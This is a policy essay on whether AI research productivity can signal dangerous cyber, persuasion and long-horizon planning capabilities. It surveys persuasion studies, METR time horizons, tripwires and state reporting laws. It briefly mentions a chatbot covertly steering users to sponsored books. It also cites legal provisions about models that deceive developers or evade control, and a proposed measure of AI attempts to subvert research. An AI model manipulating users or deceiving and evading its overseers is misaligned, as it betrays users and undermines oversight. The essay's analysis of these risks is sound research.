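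The same few AI companies hold most of the productivity data and the best evidence about real attacks, so the productivity data can't serve as an independent substitute. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* (2026) compares six sources and finds that AI companies' records of how customers use their models are the clearest. Those records miss anyone who runs an open model on their own computers, and companies choose when to share them. Victims often don't report attacks either. The essay cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement.

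Even a very visible attack may reveal little about what AI contributed. In late November 2026, according to Mynet, an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions cut millions of people off from some online benefits services for at least five days. Press reports described the attack as AI-assisted, but as of 1 December the government had not said who was behind it.

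## Persuasion as a test of the idea

Persuasion is a harder test for the proposal than hacking. It has less in common with AI research, and an AI system that wins an argument leaves no breached network for investigators to find. The official needs a way to tell how persuasive a model is before she can ask whether a surge in research productivity gives warning of persuasive AI.

### How researchers measure persuasion

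Persuasive capability is how far a model can change what people believe or do by communicating with them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence that people can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses their ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. Most experiments measure the two together because a change of mind looks the same on a survey either way.

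In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them either to a model that tries to persuade them or to a control group, which might chat about something neutral. Everyone rates the statement again, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' averages:

$$\text{effect} = \bar{y}_{\text{persuaded}} - \bar{y}_{\text{control}}$$

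If the averages are 62 and 52, the effect is 10 percentage points. This doesn't mean that a tenth of the participants switched sides, because everyone may have moved by 10 points.

Researchers also repeat the survey weeks later, calculate the cost per person persuaded, or record real actions such as donations. These measures can give different results. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and methods that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. The correlation between the two effects was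 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and method, too few to rule out a moderate link.

Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. An official who tracked only opinions could therefore miss a model that was very good at mobilising supporters.

### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the subject. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

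The study separated several possible sources of persuasiveness. One was scale, measured by the computing power used to train the model. Another was post-training, which turns a model trained on a large body of text into a useful assistant. The researchers also varied the prompt (the instructions given to the model) and tried personalisation, which gave the model information about the participant.

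| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, similar in scale but with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method applied to commercial models | 0.6 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt to be persuasive | 2.3 |
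| Personalisation | 0.4 |

If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the computing power used to train two models, the estimated gain from scale is

$$\text{gain} = 1.59 \times \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C_2}{C_1}\right)$$

By this formula, a developer would need about 160 times the computing power to match the 3.5-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o.

The factors that raised persuasiveness mostly worked by increasing the number of checkable claims the model made, but they also tended to make it less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The inaccuracy was probably a side effect, because telling another model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

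The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also concludes that persuasiveness rises with scale and that post-training increases it further, but it draws on the same experiments, so it does not confirm them independently. It reports the rise with scale in both open and commercial models, although the estimate for commercial models was only 0.3 points per tenfold increase in scale and could easily be zero. The institute gives a doubling time for hacking tasks but not for persuasion.

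### AI against debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with skilled human persuaders who had strong reasons to try. The preprint, first published in June 2026, covers 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The persuaders also included professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

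| Human persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved by about one point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

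The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to similar speeds and lengths. Without those limits, it replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also cut its checkable claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation. Its advantage therefore seems to come from supplying more information rather than from better wording. The typed format also favoured the AI, and canvassers who usually meet people in person might do better face to face.

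AI also raised more money than canvassers did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either a canvasser or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to Claude increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser increased it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the first experiments. Among those who answered, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

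### What a surge in AI research would add

Given these results, the official has little reason to expect that a research surge would cause a jump in persuasion through scale alone. In her original example, the laboratory's halving time dropped from twelve months to six, so over a year better software would multiply its effective computing power by four instead of two. If this extra factor of two works like more computing power, it adds 1.59 × log₁₀ 2, or about half a percentage point. An experiment with a few hundred participants would probably miss a change that small.

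Someone could also gain the capability without any surge. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, generate at least 12 possible replies each time, and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The second model was trained on 56,283 conversations. Collecting that many would cost about $135,000 at $2.39 each, the price per conversation on a survey platform in another experiment. A political campaign or a fraud gang could afford that, and no measure of productivity at a leading laboratory would show it.

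However, the second model, which helped the small one, was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained through OpenAI's service. An attacker who copied the method exactly would depend on OpenAI, which might notice. Good open models could probably now replace GPT-4o, which would remove that obstacle.

A surge could also plausibly bring more persuasive AI, because more capable models know more facts and can answer objections better. Among open models with identical post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. AI research also improves post-training, so a laboratory that doubled its research output might find improvements like the one in GPT-4o sooner. But progress on other tasks doesn't guarantee greater persuasiveness. GPT-4.5, which the researchers believed to be considerably larger than GPT-4o, was about a point less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o.

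Other tests leave the link between persuasion and general ability uncertain. *CogManip* (2026) used an AI judge to score manipulation by 13 models. Several of the strongest models scored high, but GPT-5.4, which is also highly capable, did not. The benchmark measures how often models try to manipulate, but in experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that frequent attempts did not consistently predict success. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* found that small models could compete with large ones at changing a simulated voter's mind, but the voter was another AI model.

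The timing also counts against the proposal. AI could already out-persuade experts in text around November 2025, when the first contests with the debaters took place. The acceleration at Anthropic had barely begun then, and METR reported it a year later. The ability may be older still, since a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 points in the earlier study, although the two studies used different issues.

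AI's hacking ability jumped in the spring of 2026, but there is no sign that its persuasiveness did. Hackenburg and colleagues found no meaningful difference between their experiments from late 2025 and the one with canvassers, run around April 2026. They did not test Mythos Preview, so they could have missed a similar jump in persuasion. But if AI's advantage depends on how much information it supplies, human reading speed may limit further gains.

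### Why influence is harder than persuasion

Participants in these studies received money to pay attention. A campaign has to reach people first, and Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested how hard that is. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, 73 wrote at least two messages. If the same advertisement reached 130 million American adults and the conversations had a lasting effect on 5% of those who took part, then

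$$130{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{73}{8{,}253} \times 0.05 \approx 57{,}000$$

people would change their minds. This could decide a close election, but doubling the model's persuasiveness would still leave more than 99.9% of the audience unmoved. Getting a tenth of the audience to talk would multiply the total by more than eleven.

Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per person persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertisements. The comparison strongly favours AI because it assumes that chatbots work as well in real life as in a survey, but that videos keep only 1% of their survey effect, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. With the median expert's estimate of 14%, the videos would cost about $7 per person persuaded. The chatbots used Claude models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models might be more persuasive, but they would need to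 be many times more persuasive to close that gap.

Trust also affects persuasion, though perhaps less than expected. In one of those experiments, participants changed their views by about the same amount whether the chatbot presented itself as an AI or as a human. A more important limitation may be that the human persuaders in these studies were strangers. People might trust a friend or a doctor far more than a chatbot, however many facts the chatbot supplied.

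The companies that run popular chatbots already reach many voters. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the equivalent of 13% of eligible British voters used chatbots to research election topics in the week before the 2024 election. In its experiments, chatbots improved people's political knowledge about as much as an internet search did, with no sign that they increased belief in misinformation. Those chatbots were used to answer questions, not to persuade. If a company or an attacker changed a popular chatbot's instructions so that it tried to persuade, it would already have a large audience, and productivity statistics would not show the change.

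### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The trial version of OpenAI's safety framework listed persuasion among four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous models. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

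OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion fits these criteria poorly. Propaganda usually works slowly, governments and campaigns produced it before modern AI, and a 10-point change in opinions about housing policy is weak evidence that a model could cause a disaster. But the criteria favour sudden harms, so they could exclude a slow loss of public trust even if the eventual damage were enormous.

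The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not kept persuasion even as a category for further research. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating it as a broader matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of models after fine-tuning (further training for a specific purpose). His criticism also applies to persuasion, because targeted training can make models much more persuasive.

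The old ratings were not very informative. Chen and colleagues point out that OpenAI rated o1 a medium persuasion risk largely because people judged its messages persuasive, and such judgments rarely match how much a message changes minds. Improving the test would have been a better remedy. Google DeepMind, for example, has published experiments on whether Gemini 3 Pro changes people's beliefs and decisions.

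The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, but the company still used the 2025 version to rate Astra on 1 September. That version tracks AI's ability to speed up AI research but has no capability threshold for persuasion. An official who relied on OpenAI's ratings would therefore learn about the leading indicator but not about the persuasion risk it was meant to predict.

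### Sales and advertising as a signal

Sales and advertising use persuasion directly, so their productivity might seem a better signal than that of research or manufacturing. AI can influence what people choose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with the search engine, hardly more than by chance, and 61.2% of the time with a chatbot that promoted sponsored books. Labelling the books as sponsored did not significantly reduce the effect. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its purpose, fewer than one in ten people detected it.

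People's choice of book is easier to influence than their political beliefs, because most people have no strong view about which book to read. The result still shows a kind of influence that would not appear in data on chips or research code.

Ordinary sales statistics would probably not show an increase in AI persuasiveness either. If two rival shops both adopt a very persuasive chatbot and their customers have no more to spend than before, each may win as many customers as it loses, so neither shop's sales rise. Advertising revenue can grow just because a platform has more users, and customer-service productivity mostly measures how quickly staff or software deal with problems, which can improve without any gain in persuasiveness.

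Companies could provide better evidence by running experiments like the one with the books. They would randomly assign customers to a chatbot or an ordinary search page, keep products and prices the same, and compare what people bought. The official could ask large platforms for the results every few months. These experiments would measure persuasion itself, including the effects of reach and trust in a real setting. Like any direct test, however, they would show only what existing models could do.

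An earlier sign would be a company starting to train its chatbot on what customers buy, since purchases give an easy way to check whether persuasion worked, which is usually missing. The official could ask companies about this before they release the improved chatbot. If the method works, the model might learn to sell very well within months, but she would still need separate experiments to find out whether it had also become more persuasive about politics.

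## Long-horizon planning as the skill both sides share

Long-horizon planning poses the opposite problem from persuasion. Long research projects and long cyber operations both depend on it, so by the time the official sees a surge in research, the ability may already exist.

### Three abilities with one name

People use "long-horizon" for three different abilities. The first is completing a task that would take a person many hours, such as translating a large program into another programming language file by file. This may need very little planning. The second is working out in advance a sequence of steps in which each relies on earlier ones, as when a laboratory chooses the data for a training run that it can afford only once. The third is pursuing an aim over weeks while circumstances change, as an intruder must when a company replaces its passwords halfway through the operation.

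Shevlane and colleagues' definition of long-horizon planning requires both planning and adaptation, so a model could complete very long tasks without meeting it. METR's time horizons, the best-known measurements in this area, mostly measure task completion. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges between its original tasks and real work. Software scores every task, no task involves other autonomous agents, and few tasks limit resources or punish mistakes. A model can often try something, see it fail and try again, so finishing a task doesn't prove that it planned.

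The simulated networks that AISI uses are a better test of planning, because attacking them takes sustained effort over many connected steps. But in these simulations, no human or AI defender changes tactics in response to the attack. There is much less evidence about whether models can pursue an aim for weeks against an opponent who adapts.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first determines how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by averaging the times of the people who succeeded. When it has no successful attempt, it estimates the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that using human time puts very different tasks on one scale. The original set ranged from one-second software steps to eight-hour research problems.

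A model then attempts the tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds. Success generally becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near zero:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ measures how sharply success falls each time the task doubles in length. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is exactly 50%. Setting the chance to 80% gives the shorter horizon:

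$$h_{80} = \frac{h}{2^{\,1.39/\beta}}$$

For example, a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6 should complete 77% of one-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is 48 minutes. These times are how long the tasks take a person. The model might spend ten minutes on a four-hour task, or run overnight and fail.

Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend, which gives the doubling time.

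The human times are a weak point. Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty in those times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the normal difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the horizon doubles every 4.2 months, such an error could put the official off by five months about when models reached a given horizon, even if she has the trend right. The doubling time could also change if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

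### From 30 seconds to 16 hours

Most of the series below comes from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last value comes from METR and is for an early version of the model.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
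| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The doubling time depends on which part of the series analysts use. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that horizons doubled about every 7 months over six years. METR (January 2026) put the doubling time at 131 days using data from 2023 onward, but 89 days using data from 2024 onward. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, though its author expects slower growth once this kind of training uses a sizable share of computing budgets. Using 80% horizons from METR's data, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months, which falls only to 4 months when Mythos Preview is included.

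The next table shows how long it would take at each rate to go from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a month of human work (about 167 hours).

| Estimate | Doubling time (months) | Growth per year | Months to reach a month of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original paper | 7 | 3.3× | 27 |
| AISI, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 | 7.2× | 16 |
| *METR Time Horizons* | 3.6 | 10× | 14 |
| METR, since 2024 | 2.9 | 17× | 11 |

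However, multiplying the time horizon by the same factor is harder at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the progress from GPT-4 to o1 less impressive, because nearly all of it fell within the easier range. Later progress was faster even though each doubling was harder. The horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, then eighteenfold in the 14 months between o1 and Opus 4.6.

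The newest values are also the least certain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. To estimate a horizon, METR needs both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails, but the best models had begun to complete the hardest ones. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

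A few extra successes can greatly lengthen the estimated horizon. Suppose the ten longest tasks each take a person 16 hours, and $\beta$ is 0.6. A model that completes five of them has a horizon of 16 hours, or two working days. If it completes seven, the curve puts its horizon at 43 hours, and if it completes nine, at about 200 hours, or five working weeks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's 20 November update, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical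 arguments.

### A signal that arrives with the capability

A surge in hacking-related research could in principle come before good hacking, because writing code is easier than attacking a defended network. Long autonomous work has no such gap. If laboratories speed up because their agents can complete a two-day project from a short brief, the official is directly observing the ability she feared, which is working alone for two days. In the earlier lead-time formula, the useful work and the dangerous act require the same horizon, so only the adoption and reporting delays remain, and they make the lead negative.

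Differences in the reliability that attackers and employers require could delay the signal further. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours, at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. The gap is at least two doublings, or about eight months at recent rates. An attacker who can tolerate failing half the time could therefore use AI for an operation about eight months before an employer who insists on 80% success would give it a project of the same length. The attacker's lead shrinks if one failed attempt alerts the defenders.

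A dangerous act could also need a much longer time horizon than the research that raises productivity. In that case, seeing agents work alone for two days would give the official some warning that later agents could run a three-month campaign. But the official could get that warning by extrapolating the time horizons from METR's tests, without any productivity data.

### What happens on real research tasks

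A surge in autonomous work can be direct evidence only if the autonomy is real. Naam, a writer who follows technology trends, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate it. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on how often agents succeed at tasks their own researchers give them. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, or nearly nine hours and about six.

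Naam already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and for ambiguous or impossible requests. Part of the remaining gap may come from whose working time is used as the baseline. METR's human times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist in the relevant code might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume such a specialist, the 33-fold gap could shrink to about threefold.

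He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 seems to conflict with this, since success without human help roughly doubled on the longer tasks. A rough calculation reconciles the two findings by treating the groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (their geometric midpoints) and fitting METR's curve through them.

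| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% values are less reliable because they are much shorter than the tasks used for the fit.

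Agents can have an 80% horizon of only 16 minutes and still be able to stay on task for much longer. In October, doubling a task's length cut success only from 46% to 35%, so other factors must have caused much of the failure. Suppose agents failed at a quarter of tasks of every length because they misunderstood what the researcher wanted, and completed all the others, including week-long ones. They would be extremely capable, but they would have no 80% horizon because their success rate would be 75% at every length.

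OpenAI's breakdown by type of work supports this reading. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that serve its models. Watching a training run can take hours and require almost no planning, while a short piece of code may depend on many details of a large system. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to fix.

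These success rates also have weaknesses. OpenAI said in September that an AI classifier judged the outcomes and that uncertain cases were excluded. Researchers also give agents different tasks as models improve. If the three-hour tasks were harder in October than in March, agents improved more than the figures show.

The gap gives the official reason to doubt that benchmarks predict AI's ability to do research, but less reason to doubt that they predict its ability to carry out attacks. Hacking is easier to check than research, so in that respect it is closer to METR's tasks than to OpenAI's daily work. Unlike METR's tasks, real networks have defenders who can punish a mistake, but a 16-minute horizon in research is still a poor upper limit on what an AI attacker can do. In the same autumn that Naam calculated that figure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was completing simulated attacks that took it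 more than 40 hours.

### Faster research without longer plans

Productivity can also rise when AI does many short tasks and people do all the planning. Suppose a 40-hour project consists of 150 tasks of 16 minutes each, and agents complete 80% of them. The researcher spends 3 minutes per task writing instructions and checking the result, which takes 7.5 hours. She does the 30 failed tasks herself in another 8 hours. The project takes her 15.5 hours instead of 40, so she works about 2.6 times as fast, even though the agents never need to plan beyond a single 16-minute task.

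Her productivity could rise sharply again even if the agents' horizon stayed the same. If better software cut her 3 minutes to 1, the project would take 10.5 hours, and she would work 3.8 times as fast as without AI. The limit is how far she can divide the project. She may not be able to split an open question, such as why a training method fails, into 150 pieces until someone has nearly answered it.

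Much of the recent speedup at AI laboratories resembles this pattern. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR heard at Anthropic that research advanced mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the company's researchers were running at least four agents at once, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. Staff still credited people with most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's newest models.

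Agents are also doing more long tasks on their own. They complete 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, which is more than saving a researcher some typing, and METR saw signs at Anthropic that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

A surge in productivity on short tasks is still relevant to assessing danger, because a skilled criminal can also divide an attack into short tasks. The surge would be evidence of uplift, meaning how much more people achieve with AI than without it, but only weak evidence that AI could run the attack alone. Officials therefore face a trade-off between getting evidence early and learning about AI's ability to plan. Productivity gains from short tasks can come early but reveal little about planning. Gains from long autonomous tasks reveal a great deal about it, but they come no earlier than the ability itself.

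She could distinguish the two by checking how long agents work between human interventions. If agents went from needing human help on over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks to needing it on a tenth, and the tasks stayed equally hard, the agents would have become much more autonomous, even if the lab's total output had not yet changed.

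## How a government or developer could act on the signal

An official can't investigate every figure that an AI laboratory publishes, so she has to decide which evidence her staff should examine and what she will do when it changes. For cyberattack, the dual-use capability with the fullest record, she has to weigh productivity figures against four other kinds of evidence.

| Signal | Lead time | False alarms | Cost | Who holds the data | Ease of manipulation |
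|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research productivity | Perhaps a year (code per engineer) to below zero | Rate unknown | Cheap to request; METR needed eleven weeks to check it | Laboratories | Easy |
| Direct capability tests | None for the model under test | Few, though success in a simulation may not carry over | High; one simulated network took five months to build | Laboratories and government institutes | Harder if outsiders run the tests |
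| Trend extrapolation | Months to years | Unknown; early cyber forecasts erred by being too slow | Low once tests exist | Anyone with published results | Hard |
| Training compute | Months, during a large training run | Many, because it doesn't show which skills a model will gain | Low | Laboratories, chip suppliers and data-centre owners | Hard for very large runs |
| Reports of real attacks | None | Few, but AI's part is often unclear | Moderate | Victims, police and AI companies | Easy, by staying silent |

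Extrapolation gives the most warning for the least money, but only while someone keeps building harder tests. Training compute is the easiest indicator to measure, and legislators already rely on it. California, New York and Illinois apply their AI safety laws to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

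Faster research makes a fixed limit like this less useful. In the official's original example, the computing power needed for a model of a given quality began halving every six months. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in two years, and these laws would no longer cover it. Legislators would need some measure of research speed to know how often to lower the limit.

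### Tripwires

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes a way to attach consequences to evidence before it arrives. A developer makes an if-then commitment: if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they aren't. He calls the capability in such a commitment a tripwire. He proposed six, of which two concern chemical and biological weapons, two cyberattack, one persuasion and one AI research. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

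He wanted tripwires only for dangers that could justify expensive protections, such as those with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage. He left out some capabilities because another tripwire, mainly the one for AI research, would give early warning of them. For much the same reasons as Chan and colleagues, he expected AI to become good at AI research before it became good at research in fields such as robotics and surveillance.

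This is close to the proposal, but he applied it only to other kinds of research. He wanted separate tripwires for cyberattack and persuasion. The persuasion tripwire was AI that dramatically increases the number of people a professional campaign can persuade per dollar.

Karnofsky also suggested pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run. For cyberattacks, hackers like those a moderately resourced government employs would use the model to try very difficult attacks on organisations that had agreed to take part. If they succeeded, the developer should assume that the model might have the dangerous capability, because no harder test would be available. Developers can't afford to run this test on every version of every model, so they need a cheaper signal to decide when to run it.

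Developers have since set different numerical thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's is double the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its Critical level partly at AI that delivers a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. OpenAI calls this speed test a lagging indicator. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, which is close to Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's.

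One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The level doesn't depend on research speed, so OpenAI could rate Astra Critical in cybersecurity without deciding how much AI had sped up its research.

After a workshop with 20 participants, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) proposed a threshold for AI that automates most of a laboratory's research, which doesn't require choosing a baseline year. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, a laboratory reaches the threshold when losing its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. If output is proportional to staff, that happens once AI more than doubles what each person produces. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had raised their own productivity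 about fourfold, so the company had already crossed this threshold unless they overstated the gain by a factor of two or more.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers track productivity, including how much code AI agents write on their own and how helpful technical staff find the agents. But they describe their thresholds as tools for communication rather than triggers for action.

### What the law requires companies to report

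California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* already requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. This internal use is where a research surge would happen. The developer must also publish the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities.

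New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will require similar summaries from 1 January 2027. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control. Faster research is not on that list. A company might mention it as a route to one of these outcomes, but neither state requires a figure for it.

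Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and draws heavily on the other two. It adds an annual independent third-party audit from 2028, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first. The auditor will check whether the company complies with the law, not how fast its research is progressing.

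CSET describes the European Union's Code of Practice as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that, before putting a model on the market, companies that sign the code must send the EU's AI Office a report on how they identified, analysed and reduced the most serious risks. None of the four systems appears to require data on how much AI speeds up research.

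All of them require companies to report serious incidents, but those reports come after something has gone wrong. A company has 72 hours to report in New York and, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, 15 days in California. The deadline in both states is 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The threshold for reporting is also high. In New York, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would have to be reported only if it led to deaths, injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale, or if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

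A productivity requirement could use the same confidential channels. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* urges governments to set up confidential reporting, possibly with figures totaled across the industry. It suggests starting with four measures: how companies divide their computing power among activities, computing's share of research spending, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and AI attempts to subvert research.

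Companies would be more willing to share industry totals than their own figures, but totals could hide a speedup at a single company. If one of five equally large companies doubles its pace and the others don't change, the total rises by only 20%. Officials would need each company's figures, even if the public saw only the total.

### What a response has to be worth

Suppose the official is advising on a laboratory's next model a few weeks before its release. If the model can carry out serious cyberattacks and anyone can use it, she expects $10 billion in damage, about the figure Karnofsky cites for the 2017 NotPetya attack. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is this dangerous. A productivity surge as informative as the one in the earlier example would raise her estimate to 37%, and no surge would lower it to 10%. The costs below are invented.

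She could recommend restricting the model to vetted customers for six months. This would cost $1.5 billion, including the benefits that other customers lose, and prevent half the damage. Halting the model for the same period would cost $5 billion and prevent 90%. If a response costs $c$ and prevents a share $r$ of a loss $L$, it is worth its cost when the probability of danger $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{rL}$$

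For restricted access, the break-even probability is 1.5/(0.5 × 10), or 30%. For a halt, it is 5/(0.9 × 10), or about 56%.

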